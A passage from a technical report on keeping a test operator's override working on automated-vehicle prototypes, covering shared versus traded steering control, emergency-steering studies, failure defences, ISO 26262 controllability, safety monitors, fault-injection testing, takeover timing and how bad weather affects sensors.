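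Shared control would also make a road test harder to interpret. If the operator is always adding a little steering torque, engineers can't easily tell whether the ADS would have stayed in its lane on its own. Traded control clearly separates what the ADS did from what the operator did. This seems a good reason to prefer it for most test driving, even if shared control keeps operators more involved.

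### Handing over in stages

The two approaches can also be used in sequence, with a period of shared steering before the driver takes over fully. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a real SUV on a closed track. The 26 participants read news on a phone while the car drove at 10 metres a second (22 mph). A text message and a beep then prompted them to take over the steering, either in a gentle curve or during a lane change. The car continued to control its speed automatically.

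Each participant tried two methods. In the baseline, the driver received full authority as soon as they intervened, and the automation's torque faded out at 2.5 N m per second. In the new method, a camera system estimated the driver's attention while other sensors estimated the stiffness of the driver's arms. Based on these estimates, the system allowed the driver 30%, 60% or at least 90% of the authority. At first the steering wheel pushed the driver's hands toward the correct angle. Once the driver was contributing at least 60% of the required steering, the wheel made only slight corrections. The automation disengaged completely when the driver had held a share of 90% or more for 1.5 seconds.

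The new method shortened the average takeover from 8.0 to 4.4 seconds in the curve and from 7.9 to 4.4 seconds in the lane change. These times run from the request until the steering was stable, so they are longer than the time needed to grab the wheel. Drivers also steered more consistently with the new method.

The equations show what the method assumes. Let T_ref be the torque that keeps the car on the automation's planned path, T_H the driver's torque, T_hpt the guiding torque that the driver feels, and T_A the torque that the automation sends directly to the car's steering. The driver's share of authority is the smaller of the permitted share and T_H / T_ref. If the path requires 2 N m and the driver supplies 1, the ratio is 50%, but a driver whom the system has rated unready gets credit for only 30%. The automation then makes up the difference:

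T_A = T_ref − T_H − T_hpt

total steering torque = T_H + T_A + T_hpt = T_ref

Until the handover is complete, the driver's torque cancels out, so the car follows the automation's path whatever the driver does. This protects a driver who has just put down a phone and may steer clumsily at first. But a driver who takes over because the planned path leads into another car would also have no control over the car until then.

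Lv and colleagues assume that the automation is still working and can calculate the right torque, and they did not test emergencies. Their measure of success also favours the new method, because it counts a takeover as complete when the driver's torque matches the automation's, and the new method pushes the driver's hands toward that torque. A staged handover could suit the planned end of a test run, but not a takeover that the operator starts because the ADS is wrong.

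### Should the human always win?

The argument for an absolute override is that the operator is there to catch errors that the ADS does not detect, and a vehicle that can block the operator's commands will sometimes do so during such an error. Koopman argues in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key to supervised automation is the human's ability to intervene effectively when necessary. UNECE likewise specifies that Level 2 assistance must not limit the driver's ability to intervene at any time.

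George and colleagues warn against blaming drivers for crashes they had no means of preventing. A company that expects its operator to prevent crashes should therefore not give the vehicle the power to overrule the operator.

The objection to letting people override the automation is that they sometimes interrupt a manoeuvre that would have saved them. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues measured both sides of this problem in a simulator for *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (2020). Their 48 participants steered a car along a two-way road at a fixed 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead, and the automation swerved left to avoid it.

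Participants were in three groups of 16. One group could not influence the car during the swerve, although they could feel the wheel moving. The other two could steer against the motor, which was about three times stronger for one group than for the other. Each participant met eight obstacles that the automation handled correctly. In a final run, the automation failed. For half of each group it did not react to an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic for no reason.

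| Steering during the emergency | Collisions when the automation was right | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it swerved wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver disconnected | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Strong motor | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Weak motor | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the automation was right, every collision happened because the driver could interfere. When it swerved wrongly, most drivers with the weak motor avoided a collision, but almost none with the strong motor did. Participants with the strong motor said they recognised the error but couldn't overpower the wheel in time. The differences in the middle column were not statistically significant.

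With the strong motor, holding the wheel 30 degrees away from the automation's chosen angle took about 9.7 N m, or 51 newtons at the rim of a 38 cm wheel, compared with about 16 newtons for the weak motor. The strong motor's force is almost exactly the UN's limit for automatic emergency steering, so a system can be close to the legal limit and still be too strong for a startled driver with one second to act.

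The table also allows a rough calculation of when the weak motor is the better choice. Leave aside the cases in which the automation did nothing, and let p be the share of emergency swerves that are wrong. The weak motor leads to fewer collisions if

0.227(1 − p) + 0.375p < 0.047(1 − p) + 0.875p

which is true when p is above about 0.26. If fewer than one swerve in four is wrong, the strong motor does better. With only eight wrong swerves per group, the true figure could be quite different.

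Because genuine emergencies are rare, one in four of a prototype's emergency swerves could easily be wrong, even if it almost never swerves without reason. Suppose that a vehicle meets one emergency every 100,000 miles and also swerves for no reason once every 100,000 miles. Half of its emergency swerves are then wrong. Until a company knows how often its ADS makes such errors, it has little basis for giving the ADS a motor that the operator can't overpower.

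Test operators also differ from these participants, who were steering manually when the automation took over and had been told that it would always help them. An operator has been watching the ADS steer all along and knows that it makes mistakes, so they should be less startled by a swerve but more ready to resist it.

People don't always interfere. In a test-track study by Britten and Hankey (2023, *Human Factors of Driving Automation*), participants sat at the wheel of a car that appeared automated but was steered by an experimenter in the back seat. They had been told that the back-seat controls were there for safety and to assist the automation. At about 45 mph, the car braked or swerved to avoid a cardboard box. Of the 34 participants whose behaviour the researchers could analyse, only two intervened, both by braking safely. Eleven reached for the steering wheel.

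These results are reassuring about passengers in a finished Level 3 car, but less so about test operators. The manoeuvres were mild, at around 0.3 g, and the participants had been told beforehand that they did not need to watch the road. Britten and Hankey also cite earlier experiments in which people instructed to intervene in emergency braking and steering, a task closer to an operator's, tended to overreact.

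Even with hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether an intervention was a mistake. One Tesla driver told Nordhoff and De Winter of braking manually about 80% of the time when traffic ahead slowed quickly, despite being fairly sure the car would have stopped. The driver could only have found out by risking a crash. An absolute override allows some unnecessary takeovers so that necessary ones don't fail.

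Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the motor is strong when the automation's confidence is high and weak when it is low. This could work well in a mature system, but in a prototype the confidence estimate is still under test. The compromise fails in the worst case, when the software has misread the scene with high confidence and the operator meets the greatest resistance.

Braking commands are easier to combine than steering commands. The operator and an automatic system may steer in opposite directions, but if both are braking, the vehicle can use the harder of the two commands. An operator who brakes too gently then gets help without losing control of the vehicle's path. Dataspeed's firmware has an option to merge the factory's emergency-braking commands with those of the ADS, or to replace them.

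Automatic braking can be wrong too. One Tesla driver reported that the car suddenly slowed from 80 to about 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather and was almost hit from behind. So the operator still needs a way to cancel the braking, such as pressing the accelerator firmly.

No operator override is absolute. Anti-lock brakes release a wheel that is about to skid even while the operator is pressing the pedal as hard as possible, and Dataspeed's kit leaves both anti-lock braking and stability control working. These systems help the car do what the operator asks, but they don't overrule the operator's choice of where to go. On a prototype, the evidence supports leaving that choice with the operator and keeping the automated steering light enough to overpower quickly.

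Regulators are still working on this question for production vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in June, as regulation number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the working group's plan for 2026 and beyond already lists ADS deactivation among the existing provisions that need amendment or improvement.

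## How is the override kept working when something fails?

The override depends on sensors, software and motors, and engineers have to assume that each will fail at some point. The operator must still be able to steer and brake when one does.

### Failures and the usual defences

| Failure | What the operator notices | Usual defences |
|---|---|---|
| The steering motor does not release | The wheel resists or will not turn | A torque limit low enough to overpower; a switch that cuts the motor's power |
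| The torque sensor is dead | Pushing the wheel does not disengage the ADS | A second sensor; a brake pedal and button that do not rely on the first |
| The software freezes | The vehicle keeps following an old command | A watchdog timer; an independent monitor |
| The electrical power fails | The steering turns heavy, or the ADS stops without an alert | A mechanical link to the wheels and brakes; a backup battery |
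| The steering swerves suddenly | The car is leaving its lane before the operator can act | Limits on steering rate and sideways acceleration |
| The operator wrongly believes the ADS is off | Nothing, until the car steers or brakes by itself | Alerts based on what the steering and brakes are actually doing |

A mechanical link is the oldest safeguard. With an ordinary steering column and hydraulic brakes, the operator can still steer and brake when all the electronics have failed, although both take much more force.

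*Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Ard, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes two research cars that keep this link. One motor turns a gear ring behind the normal steering wheel, and another moves levers that push the normal pedals. The levers only rest against the pedals, so an operator can press the brake further than the motor does, but could not easily lift an accelerator pedal that a stuck lever was holding down. Both motors have an emergency stop. Cutting the power frees a motor that is following a bad command, but it does not free a jammed gear.

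The emergency button in *Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (2017) physically cuts the power to every actuator. The car needs this button partly because its backup batteries can run the automation for about 15 minutes after its 12-volt supply fails. The batteries prevent a sudden loss of steering, but they also keep faulty automation running.

The car's builders found that turning the wheel was the driver's best way to stop the system. The system disengages when the torque sensor measures more than 7.5 N m, so if the sensor is stuck at zero, turning the wheel has no effect, however hard the driver pushes. A second sensor helps because the electronics can treat a difference between the two readings as a fault. An operator who gets no response from the wheel should brake at once, since the brake does not use that sensor.

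A watchdog timer guards against frozen software. It is a separate countdown that healthy software keeps resetting, perhaps a hundred times a second. If the software freezes, the countdown reaches zero and the hardware releases the controls or stops the vehicle. In the *ZeloS* research vehicle, a central watchdog stops all the drive modules if an important message is late, and each module stops on its own if it no longer receives commands from the centre. A watchdog can still miss a partial freeze, in which the routine that resets the timer keeps running after the path planner has hung. Checking the time stamp on each command helps catch this.

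A hardware stop should still stop the vehicle if its own wiring breaks. In *OpenPodcar* (2022), the experimenter has to keep pressing a handle to hold a relay closed. If the experimenter lets go or a wire is cut, the relay opens and the vehicle loses power. *A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development* (Strauß, Pinke and colleagues) describes a prototype shuttle whose emergency buttons normally carry 8 volts. The shuttle stops if the reading falls below 5 volts or rises above 11, so a broken wire or a short circuit to the 12-volt supply triggers a stop.

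Low battery power can be worse than no power. *OpenPodcar* is based on a vehicle with a speed control like a mobility scooter's, where the middle position means "stand still". When the batteries run low, that position can drift, and the vehicle may move without a command.

A takeover that only appears to have worked is the hardest failure for the operator to notice. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) includes it in a hazard called improper transition of control, along with a system that fails to disengage when asked and a moment when neither the driver nor the system is steering. A memory fault could corrupt the computer's record of its current mode, and a display that reads this record could then show "manual" while the motor is still steering. It is safer to base the display on a measurement of whether the motor is producing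 torque. Becker and colleagues also want the vehicle to confirm that an alert sounded, not just that the computer requested one.

### Controllability

Functional-safety engineers study what happens when electronics malfunction. Their main standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. Those people can include passengers and pedestrians, but avoiding harm from a steering fault depends mostly on the driver.

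The standard has four controllability classes: C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Engineers combine this class with the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3) and the exposure (E0 to E4), which is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous engineering. For the lowest risks, ordinary quality management is enough.

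The standard gives the results as a table, but for classes of 1 and above, adding the three numbers gives the same answer: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Suppose a steering fault could kill someone (S3) at a speed the vehicle often drives (E4). If the driver can hardly do anything about it (C3), the sum is 10 and the steering needs ASIL D, but if almost any driver could correct it (C1), the sum is 8 and ASIL B is enough.

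The driver's attention affects how carefully engineers must build the electronics. Becker and colleagues rated improper transition of control at ASIL B for a Level 2 system that keeps its driver engaged, and at the stricter ASIL D for one that does not. A company testing a prototype might claim the lower rating because its operator is assigned to watch the road. That would be risky, because if the operator stopped paying attention, the backup would be electronics built to the lower standard.

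The analysis rated excessive steering at ASIL D even with an engaged driver, because it assumed no limit on the steering torque and nobody can reliably correct a car that swerves out of its lane at full force. Limiting the motor's torque reduces this hazard much more than training the operator does.

Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, trace the idea of controllability to British vehicle software guidelines from the 1990s, which assumed that the driver was always part of the control loop and therefore always aware of the situation. They point out that automation can make drivers slower to spot hazards and worse at re-engaging. A swerve feels the same to an operator whether the software has malfunctioned or has misread the scene while working properly, but Monkhouse and colleagues note that ISO 26262 covers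 only malfunctions in series-production vehicles.

In 2018, Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability for automated vehicles. They chose C3 for Levels 4 and 5 because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* is now a separate guide to ADS safety at Levels 3 and 4. It covers design, testing and the period after deployment, but exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it came out, so some of today's prototypes may fall outside it.

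### How long does a steering fault leave the operator?

A simple calculation shows why actuator limits matter. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a lane 3.5 m wide, has d = 0.85 m of space on each side. Suppose that a steering fault suddenly produces a sideways acceleration a of 2 m/s². The time until the car touches the lane line is

t = √(2d / a) = √(2 × 0.85 / 2) ≈ 0.92 s

To give the operator 1.5 seconds, the designers have to limit the acceleration to

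a = 2d / t² = 2 × 0.85 / 1.5² ≈ 0.76 m/s²

A truck 2.6 m wide has only 0.45 m of room on each side in the same lane. The 2 m/s² fault would carry it to the line in 0.67 seconds. The fault would have to be limited to 0.4 m/s² for the truck to take 1.5 seconds to reach the line.

The calculation assumes a straight, level road and a car that starts in the middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead. It also assumes the acceleration reaches its full value at once and stays constant, and it ignores the car's rotation, which brings one front corner to the line sooner. Touching the line does not cause a crash if the next lane is empty, but a cyclist or a barrier may be close to the line.

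The calculation's most important simplification is that it ends when the car reaches the lane line. At the 0.76 m/s² limit, the car reaches the line moving sideways at 1.1 m/s, and the operator still has to stop that movement. If the operator starts steering back after 1.5 seconds and produces 3 m/s² in the other direction, the car stays in its lane only if the fault causes a sideways acceleration of no more than about 0.63 m/s².

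Such a low limit would make normal driving difficult. At 65 mph, a car limited to 0.76 m/s² can't follow a bend with a radius below about 1,100 m, and it would have to slow to 6 mph for a street corner with a 10 m radius. *Characterizing and Comparing the ADS Maneuver Execution Subsystem Performance of Two Vehicles* (Gopiao, 2023) reports this problem on a test track with a much looser limit. One of the two vehicles could not exceed 3.5 m/s² under ADS control, so it ran wide whenever a turn required more. In the example lane, even that limit would leave the operator only 0.7 seconds.

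Limiting how quickly the steering can change is often a better compromise. If a fault makes the sideways acceleration grow steadily at a rate j, the car moves sideways by jt³ / 6 in time t. In the example, a limit of about 1.5 m/s³ gives the operator 1.5 seconds before the car reaches the line, and the ADS can still build up enough acceleration for a tighter bend. However, the limit also makes the ADS swerve more slowly around real obstacles, and an operator who uses the full 1.5 seconds faces a harder recovery because the car is by then moving sideways at 1.7 m/s.

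openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system for production cars, has a published limit of this general kind. Its developer, comma.ai, states in *Safety* that the system needs 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways. At constant acceleration, that corresponds to about 2.5 m/s², which would leave 0.83 seconds in the example lane. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel might manage that. Koopman puts the time people need to perceive and respond at anything from a fraction of a second to tens of seconds, depending on how much thought the situation requires.

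An acceleration limit gives the operator time to react, but the motor also needs a torque limit so that the operator can overpower it. Becker and colleagues give 3 N m as an example, which is about 16 newtons at the rim of a 38 cm wheel. A torque limit that is too low restricts the bends that the system can handle.

If engineers put the limits in the ADS software, the fault that causes the swerve may disable them too. Carmakers usually build a torque limit into the power-steering unit for their own driver-assistance commands. A test team that bypasses those commands to get more steering force also loses that limit and has to replace it.

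### Should a monitor hand over the car or stop it?

An independent monitor is a separate, simple program that checks the vehicle against fixed limits. It does not need to interpret traffic, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the ADS. It should run on its own computer with its own sensors where possible, because a monitor that relies on the same faulty speed sensor as the ADS will miss the error too.

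*Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor from Route 25, a Portuguese automated-driving project. It supervises a Level 3 ADS for city streets. The monitor disengages the ADS and warns the safety driver if the car exceeds 40 km/h, if the steering wheel is turned by more than 175° at over 25.2 km/h, or if the wheel turns too quickly.

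The obvious objection is that the operator has to take over at the most difficult moment. The steering rule shows how difficult that can be. In a car with a typical steering ratio of 15:1 and 2.7 m between the axles, turning the steering wheel 175° produces a bend with a radius of about 13 m. At 25.2 km/h, the car corners hard, with a sideways acceleration of about 3.7 m/s². When the motor stops holding the steering, the tyres pull the wheels back toward the centre. The car then heads for the outside of the bend, perhaps into oncoming traffic, while the operator is still reaching for a spinning steering wheel.

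Sirgabsou and colleagues asked the project's engineers to apply a method for identifying psychological risks, such as confusion and loss of trust. The engineers listed sudden disengagement after a speed violation as a hazard and set the goal of informing the driver before the automated driving system disengages.

Advance warning may give the driver little time to react. If a monitor warns the driver at 37 km/h and the car is accelerating at 1 m/s², it reaches 40 km/h only 0.8 seconds later. A sudden steering fault may come without warning. Keeping the ADS engaged after it has broken a safety limit is also hard to justify, because its next command could be worse.

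The monitor would probably work better if it responded differently to excessive speed and excessive steering. A car that is going slightly too fast may still be steering well, so the monitor could cut the drive and sound an alert while the ADS keeps the car in its lane. For excessive steering, it could briefly hold the command at the permitted limit instead of releasing the wheel. The operator would still have to handle a car in a bend, but the steering would not suddenly go slack.

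The Route 25 tests do not show how well drivers cope. The team used a real vehicle, but in a closed area with good weather, daylight and no traffic. They wanted to validate the method of analysis, not the monitor, and reported no measurements of the drivers' reactions.

Becker and colleagues describe more elaborate alternatives. A fail-passive system only disengages after a fault. A fail-safe system might have two controllers and move to a safe state whenever they disagree. A fail-operational system keeps driving after the first fault, for example by comparing the outputs of three controllers and ignoring one that differs from the other two. A cheaper compromise is to store a short stretch of the planned path, which the vehicle can follow for a few seconds while the driver takes over. This requires working steering and a correct stored path.

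Becker and colleagues consider immediate disengagement a possible safe state only at Level 1, or at Level 2 when the driver is engaged. A test operator who is watching the road resembles an engaged Level 2 driver. But a company whose own records show operators looking away should not rely on a monitor that only disengages the automation.

### A safety argument for a prototype shuttle

The German car-parts company Continental took a different approach with CUbE-3, the shuttle that Strauß and colleagues describe. The shuttle is a heavily modified EasyMile minibus that carries ten people at up to 30 km/h. It has no ordinary steering wheel or brake pedal, so the operator has no mechanical link to fall back on, and may be standing when something fails.

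The team first divided the shuttle's route into short segments and listed the crossings, traffic and likely hazards in each. They calculated the minimum distances the shuttle had to keep from objects, based on the time the operator needs to notice a hazard, decide and act. Where parked cars could hide a pedestrian, the team reduced the shuttle's speed and told the operator to take special care. The operator's command always overrode any conflicting command.

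A failure analysis of an automated shuttle covered what would happen if each component lost power, lost communication, broke internally or received a wrong command. One of the most dangerous failures was the shuttle steering without being commanded to. At a lateral acceleration of 6.5 m/s², it would be 1.5 m off its path in 0.7 seconds, before the operator could react. Even immediate emergency braking would not prevent a crash.

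A violent movement could stop a standing operator from reaching the emergency button, so the team's safety argument does not rely on the operator to react to one. One monitor compares the actual steering angle with the requested one, and another checks that the angle does not change too quickly. Either can trigger a full stop without waiting for a human. A separate control computer also replaces faulty commands from the main computer with commands to brake and steer straight.

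The shuttle has a second brake system in case the first fails. Strauß and colleagues explain that the backup has to brake harder than the main system does in normal driving, because the shuttle keeps moving while the electronics detect the failure. At 30 km/h, stopping at 3.5 m/s² takes about 9.9 m. If the main brake fails just as braking begins and detection takes 0.3 seconds, the shuttle travels 2.5 m in that time. To stop within the remaining distance, it has to brake at about 4.7 m/s², just under the 5 m/s² they suggest.

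Strauß and colleagues identify failures the operator cannot catch and do not rely on the operator to catch them, which is the strength of their argument. The argument depends heavily on low speed, though. At 65 mph, stopping at 5 m/s² takes almost 6 seconds and 84 m, and steering straight would take a car out of its lane in any real bend. They recommend an emergency lane for stops on highways. They give no failure rates for the monitors, so readers cannot judge how often the defences would fail.

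Continental used the method to approve its own vehicle for operation, which is separate from what companies must submit to regulators. Whenever the checks on commands found an error, the shuttle saved at least the previous 60 seconds of data for engineers and safety experts to review.

### Testing the override

Tests usually start on a bench. In software-in-the-loop tests, the control software drives a simulated car. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the real controller is connected to simulated sensors and motors. comma.ai runs both kinds, followed by tests in a car, before each openpilot release. Repeating the tests matters because a change to lane-keeping software could break the override.

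The most destructive faults are best tested on a bench, where engineers can short-circuit a sensor, interrupt the power or heat a part beyond 130°F without putting anyone at risk. They can also repeat a fault at slightly different moments, which might reveal one that matters only while the computer is changing modes. But a bench doesn't reproduce the forces from the tyres or the position of a real operator's hands.

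The next step is fault injection on a closed track, where engineers deliberately cause a fault in a moving vehicle. Becker and colleagues outline a test in which a driver tries to disengage the system at between 40 and 100 km/h. Meanwhile, engineers break the circuit of a control that should disengage it, interrupt the steering-angle signal, corrupt the stored operating mode or disturb the data network. The vehicle passes if it detects the fault and returns steering to the driver, or moves to another suitable safe state.

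A sensible team would start with a stationary vehicle and raise the speed gradually. The team also needs a way to stop the vehicle that does not depend on the part it has just broken. For each run, it should record when the fault occurred, when the vehicle detected it and when the vehicle reached a safe state. The team can compare these times with the lane calculation. If an operator has 1.5 seconds before the vehicle reaches the lane line, a motor that takes 0.4 seconds to release uses more than a quarter of that time.

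These tests evaluate only the vehicle, and Becker and colleagues leave the driver's reaction to faults to separate human-factors studies. Companies can also inject faults to train operators. A team that injects faults only when the operator expects them will learn whether the steering releases, but not whether the operator would have noticed an unexpected fault.

Some failures appear only after the vehicle has passed all its tests. Strauß and colleagues warn of "sleeping" failures in rarely used parts, such as a backup brake. If a backup fails on average once in 10,000 operating hours and the company checks it every 2,000 hours, the chance that it has failed when needed is almost 10%. Checking it at the start of each eight-hour shift reduces this to about 0.04%.

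HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), written for the UK's Department for Transport, proposes a "Minimum Equipment List" of the subsystems that must be free of faults before a vehicle operates in a given mode. The proposal concerns low-speed automated vehicles, but the idea also suits test cars. A test car with a failed torque sensor should stay in manual mode for the day, even if it otherwise drives normally.

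Before each trip, the operator can engage the system in a safe place, if the system allows this, and check that the wheel, the brake and the button each disengage it and sound the alert. The operator should also press the emergency stop and confirm that the actuators have lost power, much as AB Dynamics requires for its driving robots. A parked check can show that the override responds, but the tyres resist turning much more when the car is stationary, so the team has to measure on the track how hard the operator must push at speed.

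## When must the operator take over, and what does bad weather change?

Even an override that works perfectly can come too late, because the operator must first decide to use it. The operator must take over in five kinds of conditions, and the ADS can detect only part of what matters in each.

| Condition | What the ADS may detect | What the operator has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the ODD | The edge of the map, the type of road | Whether rain counts as heavy, whether the road looks icy |
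| A fault | A dead sensor, missing data | Why the vehicle has started to wander without an alert |
| A hazard the ADS mishandles | Often nothing, because it has misread the scene | Whether the vehicle is responding to what is in front of it |
| Roadworks or police direction | Cones and temporary signs | What a flagger or an officer wants the vehicle to do |
| An unfit operator | Closed eyes or a long look away, if there is a camera | Tiredness, illness, loss of confidence |

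Operators make most takeover decisions themselves. The University of Iowa's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America* describes a project that tested a shuttle bus on fast rural roads. Carney's (2024) *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report* lists the takeovers from 18 drives in February and March 2022, all but one around a full 48-mile loop. Operators chose to take over 171 times and had to take over 5 times because the ADS disengaged or failed.

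The software was known to be unable to handle traffic lights or gravel yet, so operators took over 27 times to stop at a light and 9 times for the gravel road. An operator can prepare for these takeovers from the start of the drive because the locations are fixed. The ADS can help by blocking engagement there, as Uber's did outside its mapped routes.

Faults are much harder to handle if no alert sounds. On the last Iowa drive, the satellite-positioning receiver rebooted and stopped sending data, which stopped every module that needed the shuttle's position. The operator learned of the fault when the shuttle failed to follow a curve on Highway 22 and began to leave the road. The automation could even be engaged again while perception and path planning were not working. The team later added a warning sound and a flashing indicator, but could not reproduce the failure.

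In many other cases the ADS drove badly even though nothing had failed. Operators took over 14 times because the shuttle braked abruptly when another vehicle cut in, and 4 times because it responded late to a vehicle braking ahead. At four-way stops it crept forward and stopped again. Other drivers assumed it was not going to move and entered the junction, and the shuttle often started at the same moment.

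Roadworks and police officers are difficult because their instructions may contradict the map. The State of Ohio's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) describes three automated vans whose software took no account of roadworks, heavy traffic or weather, so the operators could adapt only by taking over. A better ADS may recognise cones, but it also has to work out whether someone waving at the roadside is a police officer, a flagger or a passer-by. If an officer waves the vehicle through a red light, the operator should drive. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants crews to be told about construction on the route before they set off, which lets the operator take over before reaching it.

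Operators can also become unfit to supervise. A tired or ill operator can't leave the driving to a prototype like the Iowa shuttle, which could not reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The operator has to take over and park while still fit to do so. Operators are more likely to do this if stopping carries no penalty. In February 2018, a month before the Tempe crash, Uber reminded supervisors that tired operators could go home without disciplinary consequences. *Safety Management Plan* (Carney, Roe and Ahmad, 2021) sets out the Iowa rules, which go further and require testing to be cancelled whenever the driver does not feel comfortable driving.

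### How early should the operator step in?

An operator who can't tell whether the ADS is handling a hazard has to decide how long to wait before taking over. Uber and the wider industry gave conflicting guidance on this. In 2018, according to the NTSB, Uber expected its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because of a system error or a misclassified object. A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommended training operators to recognise the limits of the ADS and take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition".

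Uber's approach makes some sense because an ADS often corrects its own errors within a fraction of a second, and engineers want to know when it does. Operators evidently didn't always wait for an emergency, since their tablet had an icon for takeovers in harmless situations.

However, a misclassification can lead to an emergency. In Tempe, the ADS kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movements, so the ADS did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The tablet showed only the route and the vehicle's movement, so the operator could not see the error there. But an operator watching the road could have seen a person crossing and a car that was not slowing down for her.

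The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The ADS detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 m from her. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. An operator who first noticed the danger when the ADS did would have had less than a tenth of a second to react and still stop before reaching her.

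Engineers lose test data when operators step in early. Suppose that an ADS would resolve 99 of every 100 awkward cut-ins by itself. If operators always step in early, the engineers don't find out which one it would have failed to resolve. If operators wait, the engineers see all 100 outcomes, but an operator has almost no time left to take over when the ADS fails.

Engineers can recover part of this loss by replaying the recorded sensor data in simulation and letting the software continue from the moment of the takeover. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran a similar simulation with a newer version of its software, which began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Replays are less reliable where other drivers would have reacted to the ADS's next move, as at a four-way stop.

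Early takeovers also produce useful data. In the first phase of the Iowa project, operators took over 31 times in 10 drives because the shuttle did not slow down for a lower speed limit. The team was able to find the error without letting the shuttle speed through a town. They corrected the map, and in the second phase operators took over for this reason 15 times in 18 drives.

Operators disagree about what counts as early. Carney and colleagues told theirs to disengage "at the first moment deemed appropriate". Two of the three Iowa operators were comfortable letting the shuttle merge onto the highway, and they let it complete 9 of 12 merges. The third was not, and let it complete 3 of 5. These numbers are small, and the third operator also had more trouble with software faults, but engineers who compare takeover counts could blame a software version for takeovers caused by an operator's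 caution.

For a prototype, the industry's advice seems clearly better than Uber's, because engineers can usually repeat a test that ended too soon. A company can also reduce the loss of data, and the differences between operators, by fixing the takeover point in advance. For example, it might tell operators to brake if the ADS has not begun to slow by a certain distance from a stopped vehicle. That distance has to leave room for an unhurried stop, so it needs to be longer on wet or snowy roads.

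### What does bad weather do to the sensors?

People are not especially good at driving in bad weather. More than one in five US crashes each year are related to weather, according to federal statistics that ITS International cites. An ADS has some advantages over a human driver because it can combine cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Each sensor has its own weaknesses.

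| Weather | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops blur the lens, and wet roads produce glare | Drops cause stray echoes, and wet roads return few | Slightly shorter range | Wipers help, but glare remains |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Echoes fade even faster | Almost no effect | Much the same as a camera |
| Spray | Hides the vehicle ahead | Can look like a solid object | Little effect | Hides the vehicle ahead |
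| Snow and ice | Hide lane markings and block the lens | Cause false echoes or block the beam | Packed snow can block the signal | Hide lane markings, but the windscreen is heated |
| Low sun | Washes out traffic lights | Adds noise when the sensor faces the sun | No effect | Dazzles |

Fog shows why lidar can lose range faster than a person does. Let V be the visibility, defined as the distance at which fog reduces the contrast of a dark object to 5%. At a distance R, the remaining contrast is about

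e^(−3R / V)

Light from a lidar has to cross the fog twice, and the echo also weakens with the square of the distance even in clear air. Its strength is therefore proportional to

e^(−6R / V) / R²

Uber's lidar had a range of a little over 100 m. If a lidar can just detect an object at 100 m in clear air, and fog reduces visibility to 100 m, the object must be about 35 m away to return an equally strong echo. At 45 mph, the vehicle covers that distance in 1.7 seconds. The operator can still make out dark shapes at up to 100 m. This calculation assumes that fog weakens the laser about as much as it weakens visible light. It ignores laser light that the fog reflects into the sensor, which makes detection harder.

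Bad weather affects radar much less. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens it. Heavy rain of 25 mm an hour weakens a 77 GHz signal by roughly 11 decibels per kilometre. A signal reflected from a car 100 m away travels 200 m there and back, and loses about 40% of its strength to the rain. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, this loss shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth. Water or packed snow on the radar's cover can weaken the signal more than the rain in the air does.

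Radar captures little detail, so it may detect an object ahead without showing clearly whether it is in the vehicle's lane. It also can't read traffic lights, which Uber's ADS did with its forward camera. When a low sun washes out the lights, neither radar nor lidar can detect their colour, and the operator is squinting into the same sun. Uber did not restrict testing by lighting conditions.

The US Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather Found Radar and Camera* (2022) summarises tests of five vehicles on a closed track. Rain and ice caused trouble for systems that combined radar with a camera, though less consistently than for a system with cameras alone.

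### Objects that aren't there, and objects that are missing

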